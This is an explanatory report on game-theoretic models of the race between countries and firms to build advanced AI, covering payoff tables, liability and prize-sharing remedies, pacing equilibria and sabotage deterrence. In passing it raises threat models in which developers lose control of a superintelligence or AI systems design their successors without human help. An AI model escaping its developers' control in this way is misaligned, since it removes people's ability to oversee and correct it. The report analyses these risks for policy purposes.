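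In Kalai and Kalai's theory, the solution is for both countries to hold back and for country 1 to give country 2 something worth 2, such as access to technology. This leaves them with 4 and 8. If the transfer depends on both holding back, neither gains by breaking the deal, since country 1 would get 3 by racing alone and country 2 would get 7. Any transfer worth between 1 and 3 would work. But countries may have nothing to trade that both value in the way that two vendors value dollars.

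The same numbers can also represent a disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose that a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 5, but country 2's government puts the loss at 1. Country 2 races, country 1 follows, and both get 1. A payment could prevent this too, but evidence that changed the second government's mind might be cheaper. If country 2 privately agrees that the loss would be 5 but country 1 doesn't know this, the result is the perceptual dilemma that Plous described, and both may race although neither wants to.

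Two governments can face different games because of a fairly small disagreement about probabilities. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates the expected harm as the chance of "doom" multiplied by how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below 10 percent and a stag hunt when it is above. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. So two governments that both think doom is nine times as bad, but put its chance at 5 and 20 percent, disagree about whether it would be worth racing against a rival that had stopped.

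### Whether a second racer makes things worse

In the RAND game, c is the same whether one country races or both do. That is doubtful, since two hurried projects give an accident two chances to happen, and each country may cut more corners when it sees the other doing so. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change. The kind of game then depends on how much each racer adds to the cost that both countries pay, compared with the 2 that racing gains:

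| | The second racer adds less than 2 | The second racer adds more than 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The first racer adds less than 2** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **The first racer adds more than 2** | Stag hunt | Holding back always pays |

For example, suppose one racer lowers each country's payoff by 1, and two racers lower it by 4. A country that races alone gets 7 and its rival gets 3, but if both race they get 2 each. Each country now wants to race only if the other won't, as in chicken. Abraham and colleagues call a chicken game unrealistic for AGI, but they hold c fixed. If one racer lowers each payoff by 5 and two lower it by 8, a country that expects its rival to race should still hold back, because it gets −1 by holding back and −2 by racing.

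These two cases call for opposite policies. In chicken, a country gains by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what, but in the last case that threat would be pointless, because the country would only hurt itself by carrying it out. Which case applies depends on how accidents happen, and we can't work that out from the payoffs of winning and losing.

### Governments that are not one player

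Abraham and colleagues treat each country as a single player that directs its companies. A government without that control might want to hold back while its companies still race each other. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and the risk of doom once AGI arrives goes up. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

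This also makes a rival country harder to trust. Suppose country 2 has three leading companies, each 75 percent likely to hold back, and they decide independently. The chance that all three hold back is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent, barely above the 40 percent that country 1 needs to justify holding back when c is 5. With a fourth company, the chance falls to 32 percent, and country 1 should race. So if a government can credibly restrain its own companies, its rival can hold back more safely.

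The leaders who decide may also have payoffs of their own. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that for an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely, which would raise the private value of racing. Roussel and colleagues mention the more ordinary problem that presidents face elections every four years. If a president expects a catastrophe to come after leaving office and therefore counts only half of a cost of 5, the threshold for holding back rises from 40 to 80 percent. A president who counts only a third has a c of about 1.7, which is less than g, and will race even against a rival that is certain to hold back.

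## When shared danger slows rivals down and when it does not

In the RAND game, a worse catastrophe makes it easier for a country to hold back, except against a rival that is certain to race. Two newer models differ on whether danger restrains rivals. In one, no catastrophe is bad enough to stop a country from deploying a dangerous AI first. In the other, a high enough risk makes perpetual racing unstable and leaves pacing as the remaining outcome, which means developing AI no faster than safety work can match. Both models assume rational players who would all suffer from the disaster, so those assumptions cannot explain the difference.

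### How a catastrophe can cancel out

David Tan, a finance researcher, makes the pessimistic case in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a December 2025 paper revised in May 2026. In the paper's scenario, two countries are racing to AGI, and either can deploy it at any time but cannot undo the deployment. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

With probability p, the AGI works as intended and is worth V. The follower gets a share f of that value and the leader gets the rest. If the AGI goes wrong, each country loses D. The leader also pays a cost I. More time for safety research raises p, quickly at first and then more slowly. The payoffs are:

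*Leader = (1 − f) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I*

*Follower = f × p × V − (1 − p) × D*

Suppose the winner takes everything (f = 0), p is 0.8, D is 100 and I is 8. Each country's expected loss from a catastrophe is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which corresponds to c in the RAND game. The leader gets 0.8V − 20 − 8, and the follower gets −20.

To find the value of AGI at which a country would rather lead than follow, Tan sets the two payoffs equal:

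*0.8V − 20 − 8 = −20.*

The 20 is on both sides, so it cancels. That leaves 0.8V = 8, or V = 10. The answer would still be 10 if D were 100,000. In general, a country prefers to lead once V exceeds I ÷ (p × (1 − 2f)), which does not depend on D.

Deploying is better than having no AGI, which counts as 0, only if 0.8V − 28 is positive, so V must exceed 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". If V is 20, for example, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20. A country that expects its rival to deploy will therefore deploy first, even though it expects a loss. Doubling D to 200 leaves the bottom of the region at 10 and raises the top to 60. In this model, a worse catastrophe widens the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss, but it doesn't make them deploy sooner.

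In Tan's AI race, a country that waits suffers the same catastrophe as the rival that causes it. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds its fire can expect to survive if its rival fears retaliation, so waiting is worth about 0 instead of −20. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if V exceeded 35, and that threshold rises with D.

If a country thinks it is more careful than its rival, a larger potential catastrophe gives it more reason to deploy first. Suppose it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent. Following now carries an expected loss of 25, so the country prefers to lead once V exceeds 3.75. If D is 200, it should deploy first even if AGI is worth nothing, to keep its rival from doing so. Both countries can reason this way, even though at most one of them can be right about being more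 careful.

### What changes if the rival might wait

A country gets the follower's −20 if its rival deploys. If neither deploys, both get 0. The table includes that outcome, with V at 20 and D at 100. It also adds to Tan's model the assumption that a coin toss decides who leads if both try to deploy at once.

| | Country 2 waits | Country 2 deploys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Country 1 waits** | 0, 0 | −20, −12 |
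| **Country 1 deploys** | −12, −20 | −16, −16 |

This is a stag hunt. A country loses 12 by deploying against a rival that would have waited, and saves 4 by deploying against one that would not. It should therefore wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above 4 ÷ (4 + 12) = 25 percent. If D is 200, that threshold falls to 11 percent. So even with Tan's payoffs, a worse catastrophe encourages restraint as soon as each country thinks the other might wait.

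Tan says his model differs from the RAND game because it describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That is a claim about how governments behave and doesn't follow from the payoffs. It may be a fair description of AI, but such claims can be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into an atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing for it had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

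Tan's prediction about "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable AI accidents, rests on the same assumption. Unlike those who expect such an accident to bring about cooperation, Tan expects it to have little effect unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, because otherwise it would only raise their estimates of D. In the table above, though, an accident that doubled both countries' estimates would more than halve the trust they need. The accident would help most if each country could see that the other had drawn the same lesson.

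### Charging the leader or paying the follower

If D cancels because both countries lose it, one remedy is a cost that only the leader pays. Suppose a regulator charges the leader an extra X if its AGI goes wrong. The follower pays nothing, so X does not cancel, and with f = 0 a country prefers to lead only if

*V > (I + (1 − p) × X) ÷ p.*

With the numbers above, a charge of 100 raises the threshold from 10 to 35, and a charge of 200 raises it to 60. Deployment also starts to benefit the two countries as a pair at 60, since between them they stand to lose 40 and pay 8. At V = 50, for example, the leader would gain 12 but the follower would lose 20. Tan therefore proposes a "double liability rule", under which X is twice D.

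Nobody could collect such a fine after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Tan suggests that developers deposit the money in advance, for instance in escrow, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the formula, by contrast, the leader pays only if the AGI fails. Because a developer that broke Tan's rule would be sure to lose its deposit, a much smaller sum would deter it, 40 instead of 200 in this example. That is still 40 percent of a country's loss from a global catastrophe, and Tan concedes that no company or government could post the full amount. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold, but by less.

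Liability also needs someone to impose it. A government can do that to its own companies, but no regulator has that power over both the United States and China.

The other remedy is to share the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. The table shows how the follower's share affects the value at which a country would rather lead:

| Follower's share | A country prefers to lead if V exceeds |
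| --- | --- |
| **0%** | 10 |
| **25%** | 20 |
| **42%** | 60 |
| **50%** | No value is high enough |

The suicide region disappears when the share reaches about 42 percent. The required share rises with the size of the catastrophe, D, to 45 percent when D is 200, but never reaches one half. At an equal split, each country would rather let the other pay for deployment, which could delay even a safe and useful AGI. Tan thinks it is wise to err toward delay, because the world can recover from it.

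Tan has in mind a treaty version of the "windfall clause", an earlier proposal for sharing extraordinary profits from AI. Such a treaty would be hard to enforce. Tan's model assumes that the first country to control AGI would dominate the other militarily and economically, and a country with that much power could refuse to pay. Sharing is more credible if it starts before anyone has won, or if the winner's advantage is smaller than Tan assumes.

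### Choosing how fast to go

Countries and companies choose how fast to develop AGI as well as when to deploy it, and they can change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models the choice of speed, and came after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing. The model has two firms that care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

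Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety work advances at a fixed speed s between 0 and 1. While either firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Otherwise, there is no danger. The hazard rate λ measures how likely a disaster is, so a λ of 0.04 means roughly a 4 percent chance per year. The hazard may grow as capability gets further ahead of safety, but the example below keeps it constant.

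Before any disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

*e^(αA − βB), where α is greater than β.*

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β. The race has no finish line, and a firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business.

Firms that follow the racing strategy always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other and with safety advance at speed s. If they are somewhat ahead of safety, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind its rival races to draw level, while the leader chooses when to slow down and let it catch up.

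Take α = 0.10, β = 0.05 and s = 0.5, and let firms discount future profits at a rate r of 0.10 a year. Both firms start level with safety. The values below are in multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

*Both race: 1 ÷ (r + λ − (α − β)) = 1 ÷ (0.05 + λ)*

*Both pace: 1 ÷ (r − s(α − β)) = 1 ÷ 0.075 = 13.3*

If there were no danger, racing would be worth 20 to each firm, because profits would grow twice as fast as under pacing. Racing and pacing are worth the same when the danger, λ, is 0.025, and above that each firm is better off if both pace.

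This compares what the firms get when they both do the same thing, which doesn't settle what either would do on its own. For that, Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are two cutoffs:

*Lower cutoff = (1 − s)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025*

*Upper cutoff = (1 − s)α = 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05*

| Hazard (λ) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
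| **0.01** | 16.7 | 13.3 | Racing |
| **0.04** | 11.1 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing |
| **0.10** | 6.7 | 13.3 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is the point where joint pacing becomes worth more than joint racing, because a firm can always get at least the value of joint racing by racing. Its rival can do no more than race too, so the danger is no greater, and the firm's profits are no lower, than if both raced. Below 0.025, even the threat of permanent racing after any breach would not keep firms pacing forever.

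The upper cutoff depends on what a firm would do if it were ahead. Suppose it is level with safety and its rival is slightly behind and racing. If the leader slows to speed s, it gives up profit growth of 0.05 a year, but there is no danger until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worth it if λ is above 0.05, so "always race" is no longer an equilibrium strategy.

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in much the same position as stag hunters. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

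Safety research can move firms out of this middle range. If s rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.01 and 0.02, because firms now give up less growth by pacing. A hazard of 0.04 is then above both cutoffs, so pacing is the only strategy left.

A longer delay has the opposite effect, making firms less willing to pause. At a hazard of 0.04, two firms level with each other will pause only if they are less than about 1.6 years of full-speed progress ahead of safety, a gap that would take safety about 3.2 years to close. At a hazard of 0.10, they would wait up to about eight years.

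These figures illustrate the logic and are not forecasts. If capability affected profits ten times as strongly, both cutoffs would be ten times as high, and pacing would require a hazard of at least 0.25. Firms developing a very profitable technology would therefore slow down only if the risk were frighteningly high. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore harm to the rest of the world, and they would pace at a lower hazard if they took it into account.

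### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Pacing works in this model because each firm sees at once if the other speeds up. In practice, companies use new AI models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a new AI model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an agreement can then race in secret during the delay. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

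The longest delay at which pacing remains possible depends on the hazard. With the numbers above, it is about six months when λ is 0.026, just above the lower cutoff, 2.9 years at 0.03, and 11 years at 0.04. Once λ reaches 0.05, pacing is possible at any delay, because a firm would not want to outrun safety even if nobody were watching. Joint racing also remains possible at every delay, so openness allows pacing but does not guarantee it.

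Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased AI systems. This version of their model probably understates the value of such reports, because it assumes that an AI system can't cause a disaster before its release.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that choose only when to stop racing for good, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. Faster news does not always help in this setting, but if news is slow enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium even between firms that are both known to be rational, because a firm that stops alone may wait years for its rival to notice and follow.

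The firms may also doubt each other's rationality. In one example, racing brings disaster after a year on average, and each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that the other is rational rather than a fanatic that will never stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, there is still an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium, because each would rather keep going until it hears that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, a rational firm does better to stop first in the hope that the other will follow.

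Modestly better monitoring through inspections could make things worse if each side uses it as a reason to wait for the other to stop. If both sides stop on an agreed date, each must act before it has seen proof that the other has stopped. If one side stops first, its rival needs to learn of it quickly.

Tan sees a different problem with monitoring. A leader with reliable evidence that its rival is years from AGI can take its time over safety, but a laggard that learns the leader is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system while it still can. Tan would combine monitoring with prize-sharing, so that a laggard has less to fear from losing.

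### Where the disagreement comes from

The models differ most importantly in what they assume about the rival. When a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model is level with a rival that will race no matter what, it has no more reason to slow down than a country in Tan's model, however high the hazard is. Pacing becomes possible because the rival slows down if the firm does, and would slow down for its own sake if it got ahead.

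The models also differ in whether there is time to respond. In Tan's model, a single deployment ends the contest, so a country that waits too long gets no second chance. A firm that can adjust its speed risks much less by slowing down briefly to see what its rival does. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible, which can encourage restraint. If both firms are known to be rational and see each other's choices immediately, a firm that stops once the danger is high enough knows that its rival will want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh show that neither firm then goes past a definite limit, which is lower when the hazard is higher.

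Tan's model also gives the leader the whole prize, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms go on earning profits after falling behind. A winner-take-all prize makes a country more desperate to deploy, but it doesn't by itself make danger irrelevant. In Stafford and colleagues' model, one country wins a decisive advantage and a disaster is worse than losing, yet greater danger can still deter both countries because they can wait and learn. Each may learn enough to make the technology safe before its rival has won.

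In one example, losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster, and one country starts with a lead. Both countries deploy the most powerful version that a country can build if each deployment has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the leader waits too, and both use a weaker, safer version if the laggard catches up.

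Safety research can therefore increase the total danger. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 percent, for example, could lead both countries to deploy something they would otherwise have left alone. Small improvements are more likely to backfire when the rivals are less hostile, because very hostile rivals will often deploy the dangerous version anyway. This is a reason for caution about Fudenberg and Koh's more optimistic result that faster progress in safety research always favours pacing. In their model, firms keep to a speed at which there is no danger, while the countries in Stafford and colleagues' model choose how much danger to accept.

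Tan also assumes that both countries have the same chance of deploying safely, so neither can reduce the danger by being more careful than the other. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states can reduce the danger this way, but a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's carelessness contributes more to the risk. Each state's safety work then makes it fall behind, while its rival gets much of the benefit.

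Tan's assumptions seem to fit a final sprint towards a system that would let its owner dominate everyone else, if such a system is possible. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last. Both could apply to the same race at different times.

Even if rivals do respond to each other, a greater danger can prolong the race when stopping doesn't remove that danger. Suppose AI systems already in use would remain dangerous forever, even if nobody built better ones. According to Fudenberg and Koh, a firm should then compare the growth in profits from continuing with the rate at which the hazard is rising, divided by r + λ, where λ is the current hazard. Let r be 0.10 and let the hazard rise by 0.02 a year. If λ is 0.10, the firm should continue only if that would raise its profits by more than 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 10 percent a year. If λ is 0.30, the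 threshold is only 5 percent. A firm that could gain 8 percent would therefore stop in the safer world but continue in the more dangerous one, because it has less expected future profit to protect there.

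## How much the first to build advanced AI would gain

Whether Tan's winner-take-all race is realistic depends on the first-mover advantage, which is how much more the first to build advanced AI would gain than the second. People who see the contest as nearly zero-sum tend to think this advantage would be enormous and permanent. They often use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in 2014 as a lead large enough for complete world domination.

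### From a small lead to dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for racing in a 2024 essay. It has reportedly been influential in US policy circles, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. The argument, as he and others have made it, goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, so each generation will speed up work on the next.
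2. A country that reaches this point slightly ahead of its rivals will therefore pull far ahead.
3. Its lead in AI will bring new weapons and rapid economic growth, and so dominance even over nuclear powers.
4. A hostile winner would use that dominance, perhaps to make authoritarian rule permanent.

If a hostile rival is racing, or soon will be, it seems to follow that a country has to get there first.

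The second premise can hold even if the lead never gets longer in months. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rival, with both progressing at today's pace. The leader then automates its research and progresses ten times as fast. When its rival does the same six months later, the leader is ahead by five years' worth of progress at today's pace. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, use this kind of argument to answer people who doubt that a lead of a few months matters. They also quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

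The third premise depends largely on nuclear weapons, because a country that can still destroy its rival's cities is hard to dominate. Superintelligence might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. But the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems even if a superintelligence designed them.

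As for the fourth premise, others may fear a winner even if it isn't hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

Political and business leaders usually state the conclusion without the premises. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" from September 2026. A month earlier, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing down geopolitical rivals. In these remarks, neither man said how long the winner's advantage would last, although the argument depends on it.

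A larger prize makes racing more attractive. In the RAND game, the loser still got 2 because it could adopt the winner's technology. If losing meant subjugation, worth −14, the gain from racing alone would rise from 2 to 6, and the stag hunt with c at 5 would become a prisoner's dilemma. But the game still wouldn't be zero-sum, because each country would be 5 better off if neither raced than if both did.

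### How long leads last

In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States. The same month, Brundage and Werner wrote in *America First Meets Safety First* that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones some months later, and that the performance gap had narrowed. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were still some months behind.

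Brundage and Werner expect several countries to end up with very powerful AI. China has enough skilled engineers, and American export controls on chips can delay its access to computing power but not prevent it. The leader also gets diminishing returns, since ten times as much computing power brings much less than ten times the performance.

Followers can also take shortcuts, either by training their own models on a leading model's answers (distillation) or by stealing the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level would stop a determined, well-funded state. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three.

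These shortcuts matter because a decisive advantage may require a large gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbering AI systems by capability. A country with a level 30 system might dominate one with a level 15 system, but not one with a level 29 system. Even a large gap might take time to exploit, since someone still has to manufacture the weapons the AI designs. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance.

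The short leads of recent years are good evidence that nobody has had a decisive advantage so far, but much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most AI research. In the example above, the rival was six months behind both before and after automation, but the gap in capability grew tenfold. So a constant six-month lag isn't reassuring by itself, and it would be more useful to know how much progress the leader makes in that time. Comparisons of public models also leave out any models that companies use only internally, and Rendall and colleagues think existing measures of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong.

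Rendall and colleagues also think the first premise may already be coming true, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. But faster coding doesn't speed up everything else. Suppose a 30-day research project consists of 15 days of coding and 15 days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 16.5 days, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. A six-month lead is then worth about 11 months of progress at the old pace, not the five years it would be worth if all the research went ten times as fast. The size of a future lead therefore depends heavily on whether AI can also reduce the need for slow and expensive experiments.

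### Whether racing buys safety

Aschenbrenner also argued for racing on safety grounds. A country with "a healthy lead" could use part of it to make its AI safe, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add a related argument on the racers' behalf, that progress in alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) may depend on having advanced AI to study and to help with the research. If so, slowing down AI would slow alignment research too.

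A country two years ahead can take a year to be cautious more easily than a country two weeks ahead. But if the lead is six months and the safety work takes a year, the leader can't finish that work without letting its rival pass. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the leader would choose to use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment while pursuing "global AI dominance".

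Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing wastes the help AI could give with safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it, so they will probably have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping if it is. And alignment would not prevent every disaster, since a government could use an obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war.

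They summarise their case in four payoff tables. The two countries are in the same position in each, so one country's payoffs are enough to show how the tables change:

| Outcome for one country | The case for racing | With more danger | With a smaller advantage | With cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both hold back** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **It races alone** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Only its rival races** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
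| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. The first two versions are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race.

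Only the last version is a stag hunt. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. But this version depends on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, and someone who thinks cooperation with China would fail has no reason to accept that increase.

In another respect, the tables make racing look too attractive. The second version lowers the payoffs for danger only when both countries race, but a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If that risk lowered the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2, the game would be a stag hunt even without any extra benefit from cooperation.

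Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is unrealistic to assume that a rival will race whatever happens, because a country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race too. For example, an American programme meant to beat a Chinese one could lead China to start one. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

### When a bigger prize makes the race more dangerous

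Katzke and Futerman instead grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it, and then ask what a race would be like.

One result is a greater danger of war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger, and each undermines the case for racing:

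- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing either.
- The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project that needs huge data centres is hard to hide.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

If China can steal the results by spying, the United States loses its lead, but if spying fails, China has more reason to attack.

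Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the danger of war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over a seemingly harmless computing project. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

A decisive advantage would also make losing control of the AI more dangerous and more likely. An AI that could defeat any army would be a threat to the country that built it. To get so far ahead of every rival, it would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving its developers little time to work out how to control it. If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over the rest of the world. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory might end the democracy it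 was meant to protect.

This is a good reply to someone who accepts the whole argument for racing, but it doesn't show that racing is always irrational. Katzke and Futerman give a counterexample themselves. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build, and would hold back only if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10 percent.

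Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide enough reassurance even if they were far from perfect. In their illustrative payoffs, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50 percent.

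### Threatening to disable a rival's project

If a country can't trust its rival to hold back, it might try to stop the rival from building advanced AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They propose that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The threatened attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. If the threats work, no state can expect to keep a decisive advantage long enough to use it, so there is less to gain by racing.

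Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja think such sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and because security at most AI companies is lax. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to discuss their red lines and eventually to accept inspections.

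Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such threats would be believable. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies sabotage. An attack might also fail, or lead to something worse. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

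Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. For example, no country has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond.

Vague red lines are a bigger problem if there is little time to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, notes that the proposal needs a level of AI progress that rivals can both detect and stop in time. David Abecassis, who wrote it, thinks automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are of months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) says that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes.

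Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic problem. A country that obeys a threat of sabotage gives up its project, and a country that ignores the threat loses its project to sabotage. If the loss is about the same either way, the country might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage would take money and time away from research. It would also reveal the country's intentions, and its rivals could then consider stronger measures.

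Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM could provide more time, but not indefinitely. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the giant data centres that make sabotage possible. Before then, AI may help companies defend themselves so well against hackers that missiles are the only threat left.

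## National rank in AI as a good that only one country can hold

Only one country can have the world's best AI industry, although many can use a medicine that AI helped to discover. So far in this report, being first has mattered for what it brings, such as the larger prize in the RAND game. Governments may also value first place for its own sake. That part of the contest is zero-sum, because a country can move up a ranking only if another moves down.

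### Goods that growth can't multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never clearly defined it. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his meaning as a scarce good whose supply can't be increased, or only slightly, for at least some years without a loss of quality. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, unspoilt landscapes and leadership jobs, whose supply can't keep pace with economic growth as the supply of cars can.

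When more people want such a good, they compete harder for the same amount of it. Suppose three attractive jobs go to the three best-qualified applicants. If every applicant spends another two years at university, there are still only three jobs, and probably the same three people get them. Hirsch called this kind of competition a zero-sum game. As Tyssedal points out, that is only roughly right when supply is nearly but not completely fixed, and much of Hirsch's argument was that the competition tends to be worse than zero-sum. In this example, every applicant has spent two more years at university, and the jobs are worth no more than before.

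The economist Robert Frank uses "positional good" slightly differently, to mean a good whose value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. His example in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) is a suit for a job interview. If some candidates start wearing expensive suits, the others look worse and have to spend more too, and nobody's chances change. First place in AI is positional in both senses, whereas access to a beach is positional only in Hirsch's, because people enjoy the sea whether or not their neighbours can reach it.

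In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) uses an arms race between rival nations as the model case. Having less to consume than a rival is unpleasant, but having fewer weapons could end a country's independence. Each country therefore moves money from consumption to arms, which leaves both poorer and no safer.

Two countries competing for first place in AI can both end up spending less on safety without changing their ranks. Suppose each has a budget of 100 to divide between making AI more capable and making it safe, and they start by spending 60 and 50 on capability. The second country raises its capability spending to 60 to catch up, and the first raises its own to 70 to stay ahead. The first still spends 10 more on capability, but safety spending has fallen from 40 to 30 in the first country and from 50 to 40 in the second.

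Frank adds that countries would have no arms race if they cared equally about their relative position in everything they spend money on, because the appeal of having more weapons than a rival would be exactly offset by the shame of having less of everything else. Concern for rank distorts spending only when people care more about their rank in some things than in others. The two countries above would not neglect safety if each minded being second in safety as much as being second in capability.

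### Having more, or having more than others

In 1998 the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested how much people care about how they rank against others by asking staff and students at Harvard's school of public health to choose between imaginary worlds. In one question, respondents could earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both worlds. About half chose the first world, where they would earn more than others but half as much as in the second.

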